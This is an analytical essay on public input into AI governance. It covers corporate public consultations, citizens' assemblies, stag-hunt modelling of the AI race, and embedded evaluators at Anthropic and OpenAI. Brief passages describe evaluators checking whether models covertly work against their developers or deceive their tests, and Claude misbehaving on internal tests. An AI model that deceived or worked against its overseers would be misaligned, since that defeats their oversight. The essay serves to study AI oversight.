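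The company tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted amendments and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things that the automated process missed, such as the importance people attached to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But nobody asked the participants whether the amendments matched what they had meant.

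OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring some and rejecting others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI revised its guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political material tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI also said that a change was less likely to succeed the higher it reached in the Model Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules at the top, which neither customers nor users can override.

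OpenAI had a good reason for some of its caution. Participants had judged each case alone, without evidence about effects at scale. One persuasive political message may seem harmless to a participant, but the company has to consider what would happen if someone ordered ten million of them. This justifies a review of the public's judgments, but it doesn't justify limiting that review to OpenAI's employees, since an outside panel could look at the same evidence.

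### Bigger surveys and smaller conversations

Stanford's lab has since run its forums for several companies at once. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash supported one in 2025 on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or making payments. About 500 people in the United States and India took part. They were comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks and more cautious about medicine and money, where they wanted safeguards such as approving an action before the agent completed it. Each company could use the findings as it liked. A shared forum makes it harder for one company to shape the questions to suit its own product, but all six had an interest in selling or using agents.

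Anthropic has recently consulted far more people. Its *Inviting hard questions* (2026) describes a survey of 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, AI-conducted interviews with 81,000 users in 159 countries, and dozens of focus groups. The company also invited anyone to submit difficult questions, and promised to report what it did about them and where it fell short.

How many people a company surveys matters less than what their answers can change. A survey of 81,000 users may be excellent market research, but it can't represent people who don't use the product. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, drew on it in her foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) and quoted a worker in Colombia who had gained time to cook with their mother. The story is touching, but it could also serve as advertising. The report would be more useful as a response to the public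 if it matched each common worry with a decision.

Anthropic's smaller conversations have had a more traceable effect. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's meetings with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, participants discussed how a mentor can help a person resist pressure to act badly. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before an important action, and misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. The researchers don't yet know whether the improvement came from the reminder itself or just from pausing.

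Meetings with a few dozen people may have influenced Anthropic's research more directly than tens of thousands of survey responses did. Researchers got an idea they could test from the meetings, while companies mostly learn from surveys which worries are common. But Anthropic chose whom to invite, and it was more likely to invite people with a background in moral philosophy than pump operators.

### What employees say about participation

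*Going public* (Groves, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, helps to explain why public input rarely goes further. It draws on interviews with nine people who worked on public participation in commercial AI laboratories and three outside experts. The laboratory staff believed in the work, but said that their companies did it irregularly and without common standards. They said that it took time and money, that managers had other priorities, and that confidentiality limited what they could discuss with the public. Some felt cut off from the teams that built the products.

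Her interviewees also raised a problem specific to general-purpose models. A hospital that buys a system for reading scans can ask patients and radiologists about it, but the developer of a model that might write poems, diagnose illness or break into a water utility has no obvious group to ask. The problem becomes smaller once the developer has tested the model and knows what it does unusually well. If the tests reveal exceptional hacking ability, for example, the developer can work out that utilities and hospitals should hear about it.

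Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are, and people who work on participation probably view it more favourably than their colleagues do. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) draws on broader evidence. The researchers first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, the United Nations and campaign groups, to see why they recommend involving stakeholders. The reasons included shifting power towards affected communities, foreseeing risks and letting the public scrutinise developers. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them about what they did on actual projects.

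The practitioners mostly involved stakeholders for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with rules. Kallina and colleagues conclude that existing practice contributes little to the aims in the guidance. Most of their respondents came from an online pool of paid research participants and worked in many industries, so the finding describes AI development in general better than Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, it fits what Groves heard. Companies already talk constantly to stakeholders, who are usually customers.

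Cost seems a weaker explanation than the others. If a team can consult 1,500 people for $10,000, a company that spends billions on computing can afford to do it before every major release. Confidentiality and competing priorities are harder to overcome because they come from the commercial pressures that outside oversight would have to restrain.

### Participation for show

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban policy, ranked forms of participation by how much power they gave citizens. She classed consultation as tokenism unless something guaranteed that officials would act on what they heard. Her article reproduced a French student poster that conjugated "to participate" but replaced "they participate" with "they profit".

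Frazier makes much the same charge against AI companies, warning of "participation washing." Companies can gain legitimacy by consulting people without giving up any power. OpenAI openly lists greater legitimacy as a key goal of its collective alignment work, and admits that a largely automated process may not provide enough of it.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that a thorough and thoughtful model constitution can crowd out democratic argument because the company seems to have dealt with the ethical questions already. Its main example is a dispute from February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic acknowledged that its constitution didn't govern military uses. The limits were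 in its contracts, which the public had no part in writing. A perfectly representative assembly would have had no say in that dispute even if it had drafted the whole constitution.

The companies can fairly reply that they are still learning how to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their methods and data so that others can check and improve on them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a public document gives people something definite to criticise, and presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI. Most companies in other industries don't ask a sample of the public how their products should behave. If these exercises were a scheme to win trust, they have worked badly, since three-quarters of Americans still had little or no trust in AI company leaders this autumn.

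The reply that these efforts are experiments was stronger in 2023 than it is now. OpenAI described its grants as experiments in 2023 and called its 2025 survey an "early-stage experiment." It released several generations of models in between, so it could also have moved from experiments to commitments.

Anthropic put a principle from the public into a commercial model, and OpenAI amended its rules on political content, so the charge of pure show is too strong. These changes affect what many people read each day, but they concern only one of a developer's main decisions, which is what values to train a model to follow. No published account describes a company cancelling a training run, delaying a launch or lowering a risk threshold because of what the public told it.

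The most likely exception is Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The company had surveyed 52,000 Americans a few months earlier, and respondents' worries may have made the decision easier. But Amodei justified a slower pace by citing the danger of AI speeding up its own development, an argument he could have made without a survey.

Usually the companies hadn't asked about such decisions. Huang and colleagues say they didn't seek public input on governance, and warn that their method could do harm if it distracted people from that. Microsoft didn't ask about governance either when it invited comments on its draft code. If the utility's manager had joined the 2023 exercise, she could have proposed that AI should never help anyone attack a water system, but she couldn't have used the exercise to ask for a month's warning before the launch. Nearly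 everyone would have agreed with her proposal, and Anthropic's model would have had much the same rule as before.

Customers have changed release decisions without being asked. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many people who had grown attached to GPT-4o complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. Unlike the utility's manager, these customers had leverage because they could cancel their subscriptions.

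But she can use Anthropic's offer to answer hard questions. She could ask how many weeks' notice utilities will get before the company releases a model that can break into industrial control systems, and who will make sure they get it. Anthropic has promised to publish what it does about the questions people send, so she could at least see whether hers had changed anything.

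## Could a citizens' assembly set limits on frontier AI?

The utility's manager wants to know how many weeks' notice she will get before a developer releases a model that can break into industrial control systems. At present only the developer can answer her. A citizens' assembly could set a minimum notice period instead. Its members, ordinary people picked by lottery, would question developers, utilities and security specialists, then vote. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) recommended this approach for AI generally in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, and more detailed plans have followed. The most ambitious would let an assembly drawn from the whole world set the pace of frontier AI.

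### From the lottery to the final vote

Sortition, which means choosing members by lottery, usually takes two rounds. Organisers first invite people at random, then hold a second draw among those who volunteer. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which advised the British parliament in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,700 people volunteered. They then drew 110 members who together matched the population on characteristics such as age, education, region and concern about climate change.

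They need this matching because pure chance often leaves small groups out. Suppose organisers draw 100 people at random from a country where 2 per cent of the population belongs to a particular minority. Each draw has a 98 per cent chance of missing the minority, so the chance that all 100 miss it is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13 per cent. If the country has ten separate minorities of that size, the chance that at least one gets no member is about three in four. Organisers therefore stratify the draw. They reserve two seats for each of these groups and fill them by lottery from the group's own volunteers.

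Stratification balances only the traits that organisers measure. People who give up several weekends to discuss public policy probably like politics more than neighbours of the same age and schooling. A small assembly can also misrepresent the public on a close question. If the public would split 55 to 45 after hearing the evidence, roughly one in seven random groups of 100 would have a majority for the less popular side. A vote of 80 to 20 is therefore much safer to act on than one of 52 to 48.

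DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* divides the work into stages before, during and after the meetings. Beforehand, a public authority sets the question, budget and timetable. The members then spend several weekends hearing from experts and interested groups, and discuss the evidence at small tables with a trained facilitator. They draft and revise recommendations, then vote, usually by secret ballot. Afterwards, the authority should reply to each recommendation, though many authorities never promised to. DemocracyNext cites an OECD count of almost 600 assemblies for public decisions by November 2021.

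The proposal for a standing British assembly on AI came from a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people. The University of Edinburgh invited them from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public instead of selecting them by lottery. This is a good way to collect expertise, but the organisers' choice of guests matters much more than it would with a lottery.

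### A council, a consultation and a global assembly

Frazier has the narrowest plan and the clearest means of enforcing it. A "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 Americans, chosen at random to represent the country, would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. The council would select three model constitutions, and some federal contracts would require developers to train their models on one of them. Developers, research organisations and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures could submit constitutions for consideration. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, would check the submissions and could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

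A developer could refuse and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so, and he thinks large firms and charities would come to prefer the approved models too. The government already decides what it buys, so the leverage is real, but the council could do only modest things with it. Its members would choose among documents that other people had written. If they chose the constitutions that OpenAI and Anthropic already use, those companies would gain public approval without changing them. The council would also have no say over release dates or the pace of research.

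Landemore's own plan, set out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* in August 2026, covers much more. It has three tiers that run at different speeds. In the first, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, this would produce a draft global constitution for AI. In the second, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it. In the third, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

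She wants the companies to pay for the early work and governments to fund the assemblies, with the United Nations convening the last one so that the companies don't control the process. She acknowledges the weaknesses of the first tier. Chatbot users don't represent humanity, and an investigation by The Economist found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of average survey respondents in 88 countries. A model that summarised a billion opinions could therefore skew them towards its own values. She responds that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. They did, but this took more than a century in several countries.

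A month later, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, turned from AI's purpose to how fast it should advance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they call for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of frontier developers and national governments. They argue it could help rivals trust one another enough to slow down together.

| Proposal | What members would decide | Who would take part | Money | Force of the decision |
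|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier's council | Three approved model constitutions | 100 Americans chosen by lottery | No source named | A condition of some federal contracts |
| Landemore's three tiers | A global constitution for AI | Chatbot users, then online groups, then assembly members | Companies and governments | Moral and diplomatic pressure |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | The pace of frontier AI | People representing humanity's diversity | Independence would rule out reliance on developers or governments | Mutual assurance instead of coercion |

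Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, takes a more cautious approach. In 2024 it worked with two partners on an options paper, which Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe. The paper sets out five ways to organise global deliberation:

- Citizens could review the results of AI summits and international scientific reports.
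- An independent global assembly could consider AI directly.
- Local organisers in many countries could hold linked dialogues.
- An online process could collect and combine the views of large numbers of people.
- Organisers of assemblies on other subjects could add AI to their agendas.

The first and last options would cost least because they would be added to events that will happen anyway. The dialogues and the online process could reach the most people, but would probably yield a range of views instead of a single limit. Only the independent assembly fits the aim of telling developers how fast they may go. Its members would still need a body to act on their decision, so the paper also recommends "institutional docking", a formal link to such a body.

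A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly launched in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others. Its organisers chose climate as the first topic and planned to begin on AI in early 2026. Connected by Data runs the interim office of Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build community assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance. In July it sent recommendations for the next round of the UN's dialogue on AI governance.

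### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

Landemore and Tang base their case on game theory. They think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing, whatever the other did. The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after it.

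The stag is a frontier that advances slowly enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Some made-up payoffs show how the game works for one side:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pace | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3. Pacing is the better choice only if 4*p* > 3, which means the rival is more than 75 per cent likely to pace. Two sides that both want to slow down may therefore keep racing because each is only 60 per cent sure that the other will pace. Better information could solve the problem without threats.

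Coordination is harder with more developers. Suppose there are six, and one defector spoils the result for everyone. Each developer then needs a 75 per cent chance that all five others will pace. If their choices are independent, each of the five must be about 94 per cent likely to pace, since 0.94 to the fifth power is roughly 0.75.

Landemore and Tang could fairly reply that the table overstates the value of racing, since they warn that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. If racing is worth only 1 to each side when both race, but still worth 3 against a rival that paces, then pacing becomes the better choice once the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to pace too.

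The argument fails, however, if winning is worth more than safety. If racing against a rival who paces had a payoff of 5 in the original table, racing would beat pacing whatever the rival did, by 5 to 4 if the rival paced and by 3 to 0 if the rival raced. Even being certain that the rival will pace doesn't help, because racing has its highest payoff in that case. This is the prisoner's dilemma, so assurance is no longer enough and somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing, for instance, would cut the 5 to 3 and the 3 to 1, and bring back a stag hunt with a threshold of 50 per cent.

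So a great deal depends on whether the prize is nearer 3 or 5. The stag hunt is at least plausible among the companies. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei's call for pacing, and in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier developers wrote that competition was pressuring companies and countries not to slow down alone. But a chief executive risks little by saying that he would slow down if everyone else did, and a company with enormous computing contracts may find the lead more tempting when it has to decide whether to slow down.

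The parable fits governments less well. President Trump has said that America leads China in AI and, Hendrix reports, that he wants "to keep it that way". Someone who values the lead for its own sake probably puts the prize at 5. One such player is enough to ruin the hunt, because the other side will expect a race and race too. Landemore and Tang recognise that the contest among companies and the one between countries are linked, since American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home. If the international race is a prisoner's dilemma, trust among the companies won't be enough.

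Countries deal with each other repeatedly, and players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can cooperate because each can punish cheating later. The threat of punishment works less well if one side believes a short burst of racing would give it a permanent lead.

### What an assembly would add to verification

Landemore and Tang say assurance requires both verification and a witness every side believes. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification, but if a developer hires them and writes the risk thresholds they apply, their reports won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

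Citizens chosen by lottery might not make better witnesses. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Each relied on its own inspectors rather than a neutral group of citizens. Chinese officials would probably want Chinese engineers to examine the records of an American training run, and American officials would want the same in return. Each side might also doubt that assembly members from the other country could speak freely.

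An assembly would be more useful for deciding what the inspectors should check. Amodei wants developers to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Engineers can measure that wait, but they can't say how many weeks of medical progress are worth giving up for a lower risk of catastrophe. An assembly could hear both sides and choose, say, 45 days. Rival developers who already want to limit their pace also need a specific number to agree on, and they may accept one more readily if none of them chose it.

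It could also make racing politically riskier for elected leaders. Majorities of Americans already favour slowing down in polls, but politicians can dismiss a poll as a quick answer to a leading question. They would find it harder to dismiss a vote by 80 out of 100 citizens who had spent months on the evidence. If that pressure lowered the prize for racing from 5 to below 4, the race would become a stag hunt again, at least for a democracy. The Chinese government doesn't have to win elections, so the same vote would put much less pressure on it.

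### What became of earlier recommendations

Ireland has the best record with citizens' assemblies, which came close to the public's eventual view on both same-sex marriage and abortion. Its Convention on the Constitution brought together 66 citizens chosen by lottery, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79 per cent of its members supported same-sex marriage, and two years later 62 per cent of voters did too. In 2017, 64 per cent of the members of a later assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a judge, favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. The following year, 66 per cent of voters voted to repeal the constitutional ban.

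The same country also shows how easily recommendations can fail. The convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but the government dropped its plan for a referendum on the change. Another assembly proposed changes to the constitution's language on family and care. The government rewrote parts of the proposal, and in March 2024 voters rejected the two resulting amendments, with 68 and 74 per cent voting against them.

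In 2019 President Macron asked the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. He said he would send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. The members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three within days, and ministers and legislators then weakened many of the others.

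Estimates of how many proposals were adopted vary widely, depending on what people count. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay by a supporter of sortition, says that more than 60 per cent were implemented. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted 10 per cent unchanged, altered 37 per cent and rejected the rest. Most of the gap probably comes from the altered proposals and from measures adopted later. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

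The first global assembly had even less effect. In 2021 its organisers chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population and recruited one member near each. The members met online for 68 hours and wrote a declaration on the climate crisis for the UN summit in Glasgow. The declaration had no formal place in the negotiations and did not visibly change the agreement governments reached there. The assembly did show that organisers can bring together farmers, students and shopkeepers from all over the world, many of whom needed an interpreter and help getting online.

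The example closest to AI comes from Taiwan. In March 2024, while Tang was minister, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent advertisements that used AI to imitate famous people. Thousands volunteered, and a lottery chose 447 of them to match the population. They met in 44 online rooms, and an AI model combined their ideas into a package that included making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes. By Tang's account, 85 per cent agreed with the package and the other 15 per cent could live with it. Parliament passed a law in July, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year.

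Tang helped to run the process and isn't a neutral judge of it. The fall also doesn't show that the assembly was necessary, since a parliament might have got the same result by writing the same law itself. But the case weakens the complaint that assemblies are too slow for AI. Taiwan went from the meeting to a binding law in about four months, because the government wanted an answer and had authority over the platforms.

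In Ireland and Taiwan, an assembly's proposals could go to voters or legislators, who had the power to bind the people concerned. The global assembly had no such route, and the French one depended on a promise from the president.

### Who sets the agenda?

Whoever writes the question can decide much of the answer. If a government asks how to speed up AI safely, the members may never discuss whether to slow it down. Macron gave the French members a target and asked how to reach it, which left them little room to say it was too high or too low. Organisers can also shape the outcome by choosing the experts and summarising each day's discussion.

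Landemore's first tier is the most exposed to this problem, because the companies would run it on their own models. Frazier's council has a milder version of it, since experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials. If those experts treated rapid progress as inevitable, 100 careful members might accept that as fact.

Members should be able to add questions and call their own witnesses, as a court can when the parties have left something out. A committee that includes both developers and their critics could approve the briefing papers and publish any disagreements it can't settle. The organisers should get their money before the first meeting, from a funder that can't take the money back if it dislikes the conclusions.

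None of this would guarantee the utility's manager a seat. In a lottery for 100 places, an American adult has about one chance in 2.7 million. A citizens' assembly represents the population rather than the people with the most at stake, so it needs to hear from those people as witnesses. The manager could explain how long it takes to repair an old pump controller, and the members could weigh that against the hospitals' wish to have the model sooner.

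### Who would enforce the limit?

Landemore doesn't expect courts to enforce her global constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments, campaigners and lawyers invoke even though it isn't a treaty. Countries that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips and computing power.

The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two treaties that turned most of it into binding law came into force only in 1976. Frontier developers replace their best models within months, which makes the comparison less encouraging. The United States could use the threat over chips to press other countries to join, but other countries could not easily use it against the United States, because American companies design most of the advanced chips.

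National citizens' assemblies have better options. Congress could pass a law that lets an assembly choose, within a range, how long developers must wait between models, and has a regulator enforce the choice with fines. The law would bind developers in the United States but not in China, so members would have to decide how much delay was worth accepting if a rival ignored the limit. They might choose a longer wait that would apply only if other countries matched it.

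### Rivalry with elected legislatures

The public doesn't elect the members of a citizens' assembly and can't vote them out. If an assembly of 100 people could block a model that Congress wanted released, people who liked the model would have good reason to ask who gave the assembly that right. Even if its members think much as the country does, the country hasn't agreed to be bound by their decisions.

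Welp (2026), in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism*, rejects some supporters' hope that assemblies will rebuild trust in politics. Almost everybody learns of an assembly's decision second-hand, so a person who distrusts Congress may distrust the assembly too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues, in a related criticism of scholars such as Landemore, that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on sortition and deliberation and neglects the lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assembly disbands after its final vote, so if developers then lobby to weaken the limit it set, unions, churches, parties and campaign groups will have to defend it.

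Legislators can avoid most of the rivalry with a citizens' assembly by keeping the final say but promising not to ignore its recommendations. In 2004, British Columbia asked 160 citizens chosen by lottery to recommend an electoral system, and promised in advance to hold a referendum on their choice. Nearly 58 per cent of voters supported it, but the government had required 60 per cent, so the old system stayed.

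An American law could follow the same pattern. Congress could ask an assembly how much notice utilities and hospitals should get before the release of a model with exceptional hacking ability, and commit to a recorded vote on the answer within 60 days. If the assembly chose eight weeks and Congress preferred two, each representative would have to vote publicly for the shorter notice, and a utility manager could hold her own representative to account at the next election.

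## Can evaluators or an oversight board act for the public?

If Congress entitled utilities to eight weeks' notice of any model with exceptional hacking ability, someone would have to decide which models qualified. The developer knows its own model best, but it would lose eight weeks of sales if it decided that the model qualified. The utility's manager can't run the tests, so she needs someone with expertise and access to the company. Frontier developers have begun to give such people access. Since 2020, Meta has also paid for an outside board to review decisions on its social networks, and two of the board's members think AI companies should learn from it. How well any of these experts can protect the manager depends on who appoints them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can block a company's decisions.

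### Six outsiders at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test a model mainly through the kind of access customers have, shortly before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the AI policy institute GovAI, points out that many risks depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. Embedded evaluators can examine these risks because they work inside the company.

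In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can read material too sensitive to publish and tell the public their conclusions.

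Anthropic chose METR, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto over what METR publishes, though it can insist on some redactions. METR may then say that Anthropic removed something and whether a finding depended on it. METR has traditionally refused payment from developers for its evaluations, but accepts free use of their models.

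METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after the announcement and covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

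Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to automate AI research would help others automate it too. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and METR's readers couldn't tell the difference because no judge compares the published version with the original. The report still raised concern about AI building its own successors, and some people in the field called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

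In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although Accenture was already the largest user of its coding product. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Accenture fails one of the letter's conditions, that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

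### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research (a safety research group), Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
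|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | It sets its own priorities within agreed access |
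| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

OpenAI has loosened its rules on publication by assessors. In November 2025, assessors still needed its approval before publishing, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It now lets them publish independently, though it can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

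Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of the team and supplies the computing power, devices and desks. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

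The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo's staff may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a condition that lets Apollo publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Still, an engineer would need a lot of courage to report that managers had ignored a warning.

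Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. A cautious start is reasonable when outsiders are reading a company's most valuable secrets, but the arrangement is less than Altman promised. It also falls well short of GovAI's recommendation of continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter.

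### What an evaluator can do about a serious problem

Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers, two weeks before launch, that a model can take over the controllers that run many towns' water pumps. She can't postpone the launch, but she can tell the people who built the model and the executives who will decide on its release. If she works for Transluce, she can also go to the OpenAI foundation's safety committee. She can publish her conclusion, subject to redactions and any delay, and say whether the redactions weakened her evidence.

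The safety committee can, or it can require extra precautions instead, according to Not For Private Gain. Access to this committee may therefore be the most valuable thing OpenAI has given its assessors. But the committee doesn't have to do what an evaluator asks, and the people who depend on the pumps didn't choose its members.

Publication may also come too late for the utility's manager. Transluce's agreement doesn't let it publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't use those results to warn her before a launch, when a warning would help her most.

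Evaluators do influence developers in smaller ways. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version. OpenAI changed how it tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, after outside reviewers commented on its methods. Reviews like these can improve the evidence behind a decision, but they don't change who makes it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight.

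When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. A bank can't refuse its examiners or decline to invite them back, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice. Even these powers aren't always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. They had been slow to make the bank fix the problems.

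### Does it matter who picks the evaluator?

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that evaluators have a reason to be lenient even if nobody pays them. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back, or may lose the chance of a much better-paid job at the company. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's own standard for overlooking recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which should reduce the influence of job prospects but not the pressure to be invited back.

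Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The point about authority seems the strongest. Friendships are hard to avoid in such a small field, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests that these ties haven't stopped it from speaking out.

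A large experiment in India shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. Factories in the state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

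The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the random assignment achieved by itself. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so a random draw would have few to choose from. Even so, a levy on developers could pay for a shared pool of evaluators. A regulator, or perhaps the industry's planned standards authority, could assign evaluators from this pool, and rival companies might find them easier to trust.

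### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. In 2019, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so it can't take the money back when it dislikes a ruling. It promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other early members. The board now selects new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can remove members for misconduct but not for how they decide cases.

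Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the board, and Meta can refer cases too. The board picks the few that raise difficult or widespread problems. By the end of 2021 it had received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, overturning Meta in 14 of them. A panel of five members drafts each ruling, and a majority of the full board must approve it. Meta then has seven days to restore or remove the post, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must respond to publicly but can reject.

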